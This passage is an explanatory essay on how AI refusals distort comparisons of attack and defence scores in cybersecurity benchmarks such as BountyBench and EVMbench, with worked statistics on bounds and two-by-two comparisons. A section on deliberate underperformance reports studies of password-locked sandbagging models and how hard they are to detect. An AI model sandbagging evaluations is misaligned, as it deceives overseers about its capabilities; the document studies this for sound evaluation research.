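# Refusals as a source of error when AI attack and defence skills are compared

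## What do paired attack and defence scores measure, and where do refusals enter?

Cybersecurity is a dual-use field because most of the knowledge needed to repair a flaw in a program also helps people exploit it. AI models now do both kinds of work, usually as agents. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions and lets it act over many turns. To learn which kind of work a model does better, researchers give it matched attack and defence tasks. Attack tasks require the model to produce something offensive, such as a working exploit, while defence tasks require something protective, such as a diagnosis or a patch. The model's success rates on the two kinds of task are its paired scores, and the gap is the defence score minus the attack score, in percentage points.

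A gap between a model's attack and defence scores can reflect refusals as well as ability, because many models refuse attack tasks on safety grounds. If a model patches 70% of a set of flaws and exploits 40% of them, it may be worse at attacking, or it may have refused many of the attack tasks. Refusal is a confound here, a second cause that varies with the one under study, so the scores alone cannot show which cause produced the gap. Most of the published evidence concerns cybersecurity, with a little from chemistry and biology.

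### One flaw, from discovery to patch

In an invented example, dental clinics keep their appointment lists on a web service. When a receptionist deletes a list, the browser sends the list's number to the server. The server checks that the sender is logged in but not that the list belongs to the sender's clinic, so anyone with an account at one clinic can delete another clinic's appointments.

The first step is to find the flaw by reading the code and noticing the missing check. The result is an explanation of what kind of flaw it is and where it is in the code. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks on vulnerable software, scores this step by asking the model for a structured report. A program then compares the reported flaw type, file and lines of code with a hidden answer key.

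The next step is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that shows the flaw is real. For the clinic service, a tester could open two trial accounts and delete a list that belongs to one while logged in to the other. An exploit goes further and achieves something an attacker wants, such as emptying a named competitor's calendar. An automatic checker can score both by running the submission against the vulnerable service and then against a repaired copy. For the PoC, the list must disappear in the first run and survive in the second. Without the second run, a model could get credit for triggering a different flaw by accident. For flaws in running services, Saebo and colleagues plant a secret in the target, nearly always a random one, and require the script to recover it from the vulnerable copy only. When the secret is random, a model also can't pass by submitting a memorised answer.

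The patch here adds one condition to the code, so that a list is deleted only if it belongs to the sender's clinic. The patch passes if the known exploit now fails and the ordinary functions (logging in, deleting one's own list) still work. Without the second requirement, a model could pass by removing the delete button. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies these tests to a real flaw of this kind, and OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes similar tests for programs that hold money on a blockchain.

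Submissions are scored without a human judge, which makes the attack and defence scores look more comparable than they are. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench* that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender must find and fix them all. A patch that stops the known exploit may not stop others. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) ran further attacks after a defending agent had stopped the first exploit, and another exploit got through in 92 of 524 test intervals (some of them on half-finished repairs). They warn against reading a difference in task scores as a calibrated advantage for either side. The gap between the scores is therefore a rough measure even for a model that attempts every task.

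PoCs are also hard to classify as attack or defence. A PoC for a memory error may only crash the program, while one for the clinic flaw becomes an attack as soon as somebody changes a number. Saebo and colleagues asked three security experts to rate each PoC on a four-point scale by how much work an attacker would still need to do before using it. Pairs of ratings matched exactly only about half the time, though 82% of pairs agreed on whether the risk was lower or higher. If experts differ this much over what counts as offensive, we should expect refusals to be uneven across PoCs too.

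### Why people compare the two sides

One reason to compare attack and defence scores is to judge whom a new model would help. Heldt and colleagues start from the premise that release decisions depend partly on whether a system helps attackers more than defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game in which a developer chooses a release strategy, and an attacker and a defender then respond. The defender's welfare in the model depends on the difference in AI capability between the two sides, not on the absolute level. Giving both sides the same system favours the attacker, because a defender has to build and test a patch while an attacker need only weaponise the exploit. Releasing to defenders first is the developer's best choice in 80–95% of the simulated cases. That percentage deserves little weight because the inputs come from language models standing in for a panel of experts,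 but the reasoning about the capability gap does not depend on it.

Developers also set thresholds for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. A model that meets either condition needs stricter safeguards before release. The threshold concerns what the model can do, so an attack score lowered by refusals would make the model seem less dangerous than it is.

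Advocates of "differential access" argue that developers should shape access to strong cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers do. They say that withholding a model from everyone does not stop attackers for long, because attackers can use open models just behind the frontier, steal a better one or, if they are a state, build their own. Meanwhile, defenders go without, and the software they look after becomes more exposed. Releasing everything to everyone would give attackers the strongest capabilities too. They propose promoting wide access to weaker capabilities, managing access to middling ones through vetting, and denying the most dangerous to all but a few trusted defenders.

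To place a model on that scale, a developer needs to estimate its attack and defence capabilities, so proponents pair them. Writing malware is paired with writing security tools, staying hidden in a network with detecting intruders, and exploiting flaws with fixing them during development. Some abilities serve both sides. Automated penetration testing, for example, reveals the same weak points to owners and intruders. The scheme also has drawbacks, since vetting is slow and complicated, and tight restrictions may shut out the schools and water utilities that have the fewest resources of their own.

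Tiered access already exists. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals had three tiers as of October 2026.

### Three places where a refusal can arise

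The deepest source of refusals is the model itself. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and this training changes the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so the tendency to refuse remains in any scaffold. Its strength varies between models. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (requests built to get round a model's refusals), OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. An evaluator who compares the attack scores of two model generations may therefore be measuring a difference in refusal training.

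A scaffold can add refusals through its system prompt, the standing instructions that it places before every task. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a third party's December 2025 capture of the prompt in Anthropic's coding tool, shows instructions to help with defensive security and authorised testing, to refuse several kinds of attack, and to require evidence of authorisation before work on exploits. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3 model, with the same weights, in two scaffolds. It refused 14.1% of the time in OpenAI's Codex tool and 0.37% of the time in the researchers' own scaffold, whose prompt presented the work as an expert's search for bug bounties. They suggest the system prompts as a possible cause, but the scaffolds also had different tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

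The outermost layer is the provider filter, a classifier outside the model that blocks a request or an output, or hands the job to another model. Saebo and colleagues looked first for filter messages, then for a marker they had told the models to print when declining for safety reasons. Across seven closed models, filter blocks and hand-overs accounted for 5,586 of 5,614 refusals (99.5%).

Trained refusal can still matter when a filter acts first, because the filter hides what the model would have done. OpenAI reports a test that separates the two layers, using an internal set of advanced requests such as bypassing authentication or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, which removes the system-level filters. A version that OpenAI had retrained to refuse less completed 95.0%. For these requests, then, the model's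 own refusals still prevented most completions after the filters were removed. The requests lean towards the extreme end, and on milder ones the filter may well be what prevents completion.

### How a refusal becomes a zero

A success rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the number of tasks set. The checker for the clinic exploit needs a script to run. There is no script if the model declines because of its training, and usually none if it declines because of the system prompt or if a filter cuts the run short. In each case the appointment list is still there at the end, and the checker records a zero, as it would for a script that did not work. If the run is handed over to another model, an evaluator who does not notice will credit one model with the other's result. Saebo and colleagues stop the run at that point and record a refusal.

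A refused run can score zero even when the agent has already finished the work. A filter may block the first request, as it nearly always did with Astra, or stop the run much later. Claude Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on average before a refusal. Saebo and colleagues found 12 refused runs, from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in which the agent's workspace already contained a working proof of concept or exploit.

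Saebo and colleagues reasonably leave refusals in the denominator, because they want to know how much a model helps or harms in practice. Heldt and colleagues want to compare performance, so they never score a missing outcome as zero, and in their cryptographic tasks they drop the runs that a provider blocked. This avoids false zeros but limits the comparison to the tasks that the filter let through.

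For example, a model might patch seven of ten flaws, but exploit only four, fail to exploit three and refuse to try the other three. It would score 70% on defence and 40% on attack, a gap of 30 points. If it had attempted the three tasks it refused, the gap could have been anywhere from zero, if it solved them all, to 30 points, if it failed them all, and the recorded scores don't show which.

### Less able, or less willing?

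An evaluator's result depends on which version of the model they test. The deployed model is the one customers use, with refusal training and provider filters active, so its attack score measures what an ordinary user could obtain by asking. Estimating the model's best performance requires elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, budget and training to bring it out. Poor elicitation, such as clumsy tools, too little time or an unresolved refusal, lowers the score. To avoid refusals, developers and some outside evaluators use a helpful-only model, a variant made to comply with all requests.

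Astra's results differ widely between the two kinds of test. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the version on general release will review code and write patches but refuses to create PoC exploits. When Saebo and colleagues tested Astra, all 860 PoC and exploit tasks ended in refusal, so its success rate on them was zero. OpenAI, however, reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws into exploits, and notes that its Astra results come from Daybreak Blue access and not from the default production configuration. The tasks differ, so one result can't be subtracted from the other, but the zero plainly reflects the restrictions and not a lack of skill.

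In most cases, a model refuses some attack tasks, fails at others and succeeds at the rest. If it patches more flaws than it exploits, the two scores alone can't show whether the gap comes from weaker attack skill or from refusals by the model or the filters around it.

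## How can refusals create, hide or reverse a gap?

### What customers get and what the model can do

A deployed model's attack score measures what customers can get by asking, so it should include refusals, but they are a source of error when the aim is to measure the full capability of the same weights.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish results from tests both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate the harm that someone with unrestricted access could do, for instance after stealing the weights. Tests of the deployed model give only a lower bound on the harm, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.

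Their chemistry test of four 2024 models shows that models with similar ability can behave very differently. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions that the models almost never refused. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% for accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A user with bad intentions would therefore have got far more chemistry knowledge out of GPT-4o.

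### The arithmetic of a false gap

If the checker gives every refused task a zero, then

observed score = (1 − refusal rate) × success given compliance

where success given compliance is the success rate among the tasks that the model did not refuse.

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 flaws and sets one attack task and one defence task for each. The model could solve 60 of the attack tasks and 60 of the defence tasks, so the true gap is zero. It attempts every defence task and scores 60. It refuses 40 attack tasks at random and solves 60% of the other 60, so it scores 36. The evaluator reports a 24-point gap that is entirely due to refusals.

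When refusals are random, the points lost equal the refusal rate times the true attack ability (here 0.4 × 60 = 24). The same refusal rate therefore takes more points from a strong model than from a weak one. A model that could solve only 10 of the attack tasks would lose 4 points. If a developer's models improve equally at attack and defence while the refusal rate stays at 40%, the false gap grows with every generation, and defence will appear to improve faster than attack.

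Refusals can also hide or reverse a real gap. A model that could solve 80 attack tasks and 60 defence tasks has a true gap of −20. If it refuses a quarter of the attack tasks at random, it scores 60 on both sides and the gap disappears. If it refuses half of them, it scores 40 on attack and appears to be 20 points better at defence. Refusals of defence tasks have the opposite effect. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports refusal rates on defensive work from zero for log analysis to 43.8% for system hardening, so we can't assume that refusals leave the defence score unaffected.

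### How far off the reported gap could be

The evaluator in the example doesn't know how many of the 40 refused tasks the model could have solved. The model solved 36 of the tasks it tried, so its attack ability lies between 36 and 76. Its defence score is 60, so the true gap (defence minus attack) lies between −16 and +24, and the evaluator can't tell whether the model is better at attack or defence.

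Statisticians call these worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. The gap is "partially identified", which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines as the observed data being compatible with more than one value. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) uses the law of total probability to show that the bounds on a score are as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing. For paired scores, the true gap lies between the reported gap minus the attack refusal rate and the reported gap plus the defence refusal rate. Refusals could therefore have created a reported advantage for defence unless it is larger than the attack refusal rate. In the example, the advantage is 24 points and the attack refusal rate is 40%. GPT-6 Astra refused every attack task that Saebo and colleagues set, so the bounds on its score for those tasks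 are 0 and 100.

Adding more tasks doesn't narrow the bounds. With 10,000 flaws and the same refusal rate, random noise would be much lower, but the bounds would still be 40 points apart. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the general point that such bounds narrow only with a different and better type of data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes. Getting the model to attempt the existing tasks would therefore help an evaluator more than writing new ones.

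Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran tried them in 1953 on surveys with missing answers and gave them up for that reason. But evaluators can narrow the bounds without assuming enough to get a single number. For example, they might assume that the refused tasks were on average no easier than the attempted ones. The model would then have solved at most 60% of the 40 refused tasks, or 24, and its attack ability would be at most 60. The true gap would lie between 0 and +24, which rules out an advantage for attack. This conclusion depends on the assumption, so evaluators would need some evidence about which tasks the model refuses.

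### Why dropping the refused tasks is no cure

One way to correct for refusals is to leave refused tasks out and report success given compliance, which is the success rate on the tasks the model tried. In the first example, the model solved 36 of the 60 attack tasks it tried, which gives 60%, its true ability. The method works here because the refusals were random, so the model would have done as well on the refused tasks as on the others. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random".

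Now suppose the model refuses the 40 hardest attack tasks, of which it could have solved 10. It solves 50 of the remaining 60, so its success given compliance is 83%. Compared with a defence score of 60%, that looks like a 23-point advantage for attack, although the model is equally good at both. Scoring the refusals as zero would have given defence a false advantage of 10 points, so dropping them more than doubles the error and reverses its direction. If the model instead refuses the 40 easiest tasks, dropping the refusals falsely favours defence.

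| Attack tasks refused | Score with refusals as zero | Success given compliance | Worst-case bounds | True ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 at random | 36 | 60% | 36 to 76 | 60 |
| 40 hardest (10 solvable) | 50 | 83% | 50 to 90 | 60 |
| 40 easiest (35 solvable) | 25 | 42% | 25 to 65 | 60 |

Survey researchers have long had the same trouble with questions about income. If richer people are less willing to answer, the average of the answers comes out too low, and interviewing more people won't fix it. Such data are called "missing not at random" because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself.

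Refusals are probably like this too, since developers aim them at particular requests, but the pattern is hard to guess in advance. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk PoCs in Saebo and colleagues' benchmark and 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, the reverse of what you would expect of a safety measure. Risk isn't the same as difficulty, but a model with this pattern could easily be refusing the easier tasks. Refusals can also cluster for no obvious reason. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used language models to judge texts in four kinds of task, none about security. One Claude Sonnet model refused about a quarter of the time when asked to pick the more relevant of two passages from a Covid-19 collection, and never on the other three tasks.

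The same problem affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted, and Opus 4.8 completed 60.3% of those it accepted. Saebo and colleagues take this as a sign that Opus 5.5 is more capable. They may well be right, but part of the difference could come from which tasks each model attempted, because Opus 5.5 accepted only 37.6% of the safe requests and Opus 4.8 accepted a larger and different set.

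An evaluator who drops refusals should at least publish how many there were, so that readers can work out the bounds. Some evaluations filter refusals out before scoring. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on bias tests, points out that the results then don't show any difference in how often a model refuses.

### Comparing two versions of the model on both sides

A more direct approach is to give the same tasks to a helpful-only version of the model to collect the missing outcomes. That version's attack score isn't enough by itself, because the training that removed refusals may also have changed the model's general ability. Running the helpful-only version on the defence tasks as well gives a two-by-two comparison, shown here with invented scores.

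| | Attack | Defence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 36 | 60 | +24 |
| Helpful-only model | 58 | 57 | −1 |
| Change | +22 | −3 | −25 |

The attack score rises by 22 points and the defence score falls by 3. The fall suggests that retraining slightly reduced the model's general ability. If retraining also lowered the attack score by 3 points, then removing the restrictions must have raised it by 25. This attack-specific effect accounts for the whole of the deployed model's 24-point gap. Economists use the same subtraction, called "difference in differences", to estimate the effect of a policy that reached one group and not another.

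The estimate is noisier than a single score because it combines four scores. If each score is based on 100 tasks and the scores are treated as independent, the standard error is about 10 points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 6 to 44. Giving both versions the same tasks usually narrows the interval, but a modest effect is still hard to detect with a small benchmark.

The calculation assumes that any general difference between the two versions moves both sides by the same number of points. There are several ways for that to go wrong:

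- Retraining may teach attack skills. If developers remove refusals by training the model on worked exploits, the attack score rises partly because the model has learned something.
- The deployed model may refuse defence tasks too. Removing those refusals raises the defence score, and the subtraction then understates how much refusals lowered the attack score.
- One score may be near its limit. A model that already patches 98% of the flaws has almost no room to improve on defence, so a general improvement shows up mostly on the attack side.
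- A general loss may be proportional. If the retrained model is a tenth worse at everything, it loses 8 points from a score of 80 but only 4 from a score of 40.

The helpful-only version may still refuse. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused, and that Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" model without stating its refusal rate. Leftover refusals make the attack-specific effect look smaller than it is. A developer cannot always go back to a version from before the safety training, because that training may teach refusal and other goals together. If it can't, it has to build a helpful-only model, which can introduce new differences.

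Ideally, the two versions would differ only in their restrictions. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why, although it compares two kinds of safety training and has no helpful-only model. It tests one pair of models with the same architecture, data and training recipe apart from the safety method, and a second pair, the products o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and overall ability. The results were broadly similar, but only the first pair can show that the safety method caused the difference. A two-by-two comparison needs a pair matched in the same way, so this year's model shouldn't be paired with a helpful-only version of last year's.

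### Help that stops short

All of this arithmetic depends on recognising refusals, and newer training methods make that harder. Yuan and colleagues describe "safe completions", the training method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse. With safe completions, a model can also give general guidance that leaves out the working details. During training, each response gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a model that can't safely give the full answer still gets some reward for offering a safer alternative. Yuan and colleagues say that a simple choice between complying and refusing is especially unsuitable for dual-use fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

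That is sensible for customers, but it makes refusals harder for evaluators to count. Asked for an exploit, a model trained in this way might explain the flaw and recommend a repair. The checker finds no working script and records a failure rather than a refusal. Suppose the model from the first example gives general guidance on the 40 attack tasks instead of refusing them. It still scores 36, but its refusal rate is now zero, so the worst-case bounds are both 36. The evaluator would report an attack ability of exactly 36 for a model whose true ability is 60. The bounds are valid only if the evaluator has counted every task on which the model held back.

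*RefusalBench* (2026) identifies nine models that refused fewer than half of the dual-use biology requests but gave only partial assistance on 10% or more of them. Some of these partial answers were complete protocols with a disclaimer attached, and others steered the user towards harmless information. A yes-or-no measure of refusal can't distinguish the complete protocols from the redirected answers, which give the user almost nothing.

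Searching for typical refusal phrases misses many refusals as well. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a method that recognises refusals by their opening phrases. Of the refusals it missed, 37% opened by deflecting the request, 26% opened by pushing back on it, and 25% were plain refusals in words that weren't on the list. Phrase matching also produces false alarms. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, a hand check of 67 matches found that four were substantive answers with a refusal phrase in the middle. The marker that Saebo and colleagues told models to print doesn't depend on how a refusal is worded, but it is unlikely to appear when a model quietly gives less than it could.

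Evaluators could instead ask another language model to grade how much help each response gives, but the grades may depend on how the instructions are worded. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 language-model judges by rewording their instructions without changing the meaning, and subtracted the inconsistency that the judges showed when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points on a five-point scale for the coherence of summaries, and by about 6 on a yes-or-no question about facts. Collapsing the five points into two removed more than half of the effect. The study didn't cover refusals, but evaluators who grade them may face a similar choice between a coarse label that hides partial help and a finer scale that is more sensitive to wording.

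Comparing a model with itself looks more promising to me than any of these, but it needs specially written tasks. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) holds the underlying task roughly fixed and varies the apparent purpose between harmless, dual-use and malicious. If a model supplies the details for the harmless version but omits them from the others, it is evidently withholding details it can produce.

### Deliberate underperformance

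A model could also fail on purpose to conceal its abilities during an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. On an attack task, a sandbagging model might submit a plausible script with a deliberate error, which an evaluator would take for a lack of skill. The experiments below all use models that researchers prompted or trained to underperform, so they show how hard sandbagging is to detect but not how often it happens.

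One method for detecting sandbagging comes from clinical psychology. Someone who guesses on a series of two-choice questions should get about half of them right, so someone who scores far below half must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models and found that, when told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), treats this preference as a possible warning sign, but notes that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers. Neither test would help much with exploits. A script written by guesswork almost never works, so a sandbagging model could not score noticeably below chance.

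Code may be harder to sandbag than multiple-choice questions. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models under pressure to underperform on coding tasks stated in their reasoning that they would do badly, then wrote correct code. This is mildly reassuring because exploits and patches are code too, but it is only weak evidence that more capable models would also fail to underperform.

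*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test, a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It gave the three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it had classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones. With a further 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right.

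Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less when the aim is only to measure ability, because the evaluator wants the model's best performance whatever was holding it back. The sandbagging models all had a simple password lock and were built from one base model. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to restore.

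Training the models not to refuse, by contrast, did not reliably remove the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues add that such training might even cause it, if it removes open refusals but not the reluctance behind them. A helpful-only model trained this way would refuse almost nothing but still do badly on attack tasks, and in a two-by-two comparison its low score would look like a lack of skill.

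## What do benchmarks that score both sides show?

BountyBench and EVMbench both score AI agents on exploiting and patching software flaws. In BountyBench, agents with coding tools patched far more flaws than they exploited, while in EVMbench agents did better at exploiting than patching. Refusals of attack tasks can only lower the attack score, so they could have created part of the gap in BountyBench but not the one in EVMbench.

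### BountyBench: one model in two scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues built BountyBench from 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems. An organisation had paid a reward for each flaw, from $10 to $30,485. On Exploit tasks, the agent gets the original report of the flaw and has to write a working exploit. On Patch tasks, it gets details of the flaw and has to repair it. On Detect tasks, the agent has to find a flaw for itself, but it must also submit an exploit as proof, so these belong on the attack side too. Each agent had up to three attempts at every task and stopped at its first success. The latest version of the paper, whose figures differ from those in earlier versions, gives these scores:

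| Model and scaffold | Refusals | Exploit | Patch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Codex CLI | 14.1% | 47.5% | 90.0% | +42.5 |
| o4-mini, Codex CLI | 11.2% | 32.5% | 90.0% | +57.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | none found | 57.5% | 87.5% | +30.0 |
| o3, researchers' scaffold | 0.37% | 37.5% | 35.0% | −2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, researchers' scaffold | none found | 67.5% | 60.0% | −7.5 |
| GPT-4.1, researchers' scaffold | none found | 55.0% | 50.0% | −5.0 |
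| Gemini 2.5 Pro, researchers' scaffold | none found | 40.0% | 45.0% | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, researchers' scaffold | none found | 37.5% | 50.0% | +12.5 |

The o3 model scored 42.5 points higher on Patch than on Exploit in OpenAI's Codex CLI, but its two scores were almost equal in the researchers' own scaffold. The gap opened because its Patch score was 55 points higher in Codex, while its Exploit score was only 10 points higher. o3 also refused far more often in Codex, but this doesn't explain the gap, because refusals would have lowered the Exploit score, and that score rose.

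The 10-point difference on Exploit is only four tasks (19 solved against 15), and the confidence intervals overlap, so Codex may not have helped o3 exploit flaws at all. The difference on Patch is much too large to be due to chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers a better test, because Zhang and colleagues found no refusals from it in either scaffold. Its gap still swung by 37.5 points, from −7.5 in the researchers' scaffold to +30 in Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with a swing of 45 points for o3. If the coding tools had the same effect on both models, refusals would account for the remaining 7.5 points of o3's swing. But with only 40 tasks on each side, the standard error of that estimate is about 20 points, so refusals could have contributed nothing or a large amount.

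The Claude comparison also has weaknesses. The model used its extended thinking mode only in the researchers' scaffold, and Zhang and colleagues credit that mode for its strong Exploit score. They also looked for refusals by searching the logs for terms such as "sorry" and "ethic", which can miss some. Even so, many refusals would have to have been missed to explain a 27.5-point rise in Claude's Patch score, since refusing attack tasks doesn't improve patching.

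### Why the patch scores rose

Codex has a tool for editing files. The model writes its changes in a fixed format, and the tool checks them before applying them and returns a clear error message if the check fails. In the researchers' scaffold, the model has only a command line. On one task, GPT-4.1 spent many of its turns trying to apply its own patch to the file.

Zhang and colleagues partly credit the editing tool for the high Patch scores, and their breakdown of the results fits this. In Codex, o3 stopped the known exploit for 39 of the 40 flaws and kept the software working in 36 of those cases. In the researchers' scaffold, it stopped the exploit for only 20 flaws and kept the software working in 14.

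The researchers' scaffold also limited the model to 50 calls, with at most 8,192 tokens of input and 8,192 of output, while the coding tools had no such limits. A model repairing a large codebase without breaking it may need to read much more than 8,192 tokens. Because the tools and the limits changed together, the benchmark can't show which mattered more.

The o3 result probably overstates how much coding tools help models in general. Of the five models in the researchers' scaffold, o3 was the worst at stopping the known exploit. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each stopped it for 34 flaws under the same limits. o3 seems to have been poorly suited to that scaffold, so it had more room to improve in Codex.

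### How much could the refusals have hidden?

Refusals may still have affected o3's Exploit score in Codex. To work out their effect, we would need to know how many occurred on Exploit tasks, and Zhang and colleagues don't break refusals down by task type. They also don't state what the 14.1% is a share of.

The refusal rate is probably a share of attempts. Each agent faced 200 tasks (40 flaws, each with one Exploit task, one Patch task and three Detect tasks with different amounts of information). One refusal in 200 attempts would be 0.5%, so the 0.37% for o3 in the researchers' scaffold must be based on more than 200 attempts, for example two refusals in 540.

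On that assumption, o3 in Codex must have made between 320 and 600 attempts, given its scores, and so refused between about 45 and 85 times. It never solved 21 of the Exploit tasks, which took up 63 attempts. If all the refusals fell on those tasks, o3 could have refused at least 15 of the 21 on every attempt, and its true Exploit score could be 85% or higher. If they all fell on Detect tasks, the refusals didn't lower its Exploit score. The refused attempts ended without an exploit script, which suggests they were on Exploit or Detect tasks but doesn't show which. Zhang and colleagues have published their logs, so the question could be settled by counting the refusals on each type of task.

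Allowing three attempts per task also changes how much a given refusal rate lowers the score. Suppose an agent refuses 14.1% of attempts at random and solves the task whenever it doesn't refuse. It misses a task only when it refuses all three times, which happens for 0.141³, or about 0.3%, of tasks. If it instead refuses the same 14.1% of tasks every time, the extra attempts don't help and its score falls by 14.1 percentage points.

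The extra attempts give less protection against refusals on hard tasks, because the agent is more likely to need every attempt. An agent with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt would solve 48.8% of tasks within three attempts if it never refused. Random refusals would reduce this to 43.2%, only slightly better than the 41.9% it would solve if it refused the same tasks every time.

Zhang and colleagues report that refusals occurred across different flaws, with no sign that particular flaws triggered them, which is some evidence against clustering by flaw. But o3 could still have refused one type of task much more than another, and that kind of clustering matters most for paired scores.

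### EVMbench: attack ahead of defence

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. It tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. On Exploit tasks, the agent has to drain a contract's funds on a private test blockchain. On Patch tasks, it has to remove the flaw and keep the contract working. On Detect tasks, it has to write an audit report, not an exploit, so these tasks count as defence, unlike the Detect tasks in BountyBench.

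GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on Exploit in Codex CLI, up from 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI's announcement includes no Patch score for comparison, but OpenAI reports that agents did best on Exploit and worse on Detect and Patch. Its explanation is that an attacking agent has a clear goal and can keep trying until it has drained the funds, while a patching agent has to remove a subtle flaw without breaking anything else. OpenAI adds that auditing agents sometimes stop after finding one problem.

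The announcement doesn't report refusal rates or whether the models ran with the restrictions that ordinary customers face. This omission matters less for the direction of the gap than it does in BountyBench, because refusals could have put attack ahead only if agents had declined many of the Patch or Detect tasks.

A bigger problem is that the two sides are tested on different sets of flaws. The original Detect tasks covered 120 flaws, but the Exploit tasks covered only 24 of them. For Patch, OpenAI selected flaws that an agent could repair without stopping the code from compiling. Part of the difference between the scores may therefore come from the choice of flaws for each set.

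EVMbench's list of flaws has also changed, from 120 to 117, and its top Exploit score from 72.2% to 71.0%. OpenAI's announcement now gives the new figures without explaining the revision. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, checked some of the newer entries and concluded that four flaws rated as high severity could not be exploited. One supposed attack relied on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping round to a huge number, but the contract's programming language has built-in checks that cancel any transaction in which this happens. Errors like these distort the defence score, because an auditing agent gains credit for reporting a flaw that isn't real and loses credit for correctly leaving it out.

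### The re-run of EVMbench

Outside researchers got much lower attack scores from the same model. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, ran the Detect tasks with 26 combinations of model, scaffold and settings, and the Exploit tasks with 15. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41.4% and 49.7% on Exploit in Codex CLI, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it. OpenAI's original figure for the same tasks was 72.2%. The best Exploit score in the re-run was 61.1%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

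Refusals are one possible reason for the drop. OpenAI may have tested its own model with fewer restrictions than outsiders get, in which case the re-run would contain refusals that the original did not. This is a guess, because OpenAI does not mention in its announcement what access it used, and Peng and colleagues report no refusals.

There are other explanations. Peng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and they warn that such services may not always supply exactly the model they name. They also ran most combinations only once. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% on Exploit with low reasoning effort, 16.7% with medium, 23.6% with high and 29.2% with the highest setting. These scores don't consistently rise or fall with effort, which suggests that a single run on 24 flaws can be quite inaccurate.

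The re-run can't show whether the gap itself would persist, because Peng and colleagues left out the Patch tasks. Their reason was that most of the difficulty in patching is finding the flaw, which Detect already measures.

### Benchmarks that score only one side

An evaluator without a benchmark that scores both attack and defence might take the two scores from different sources. Two benchmarks from 2026 show why this is risky, even apart from differences between the tasks.

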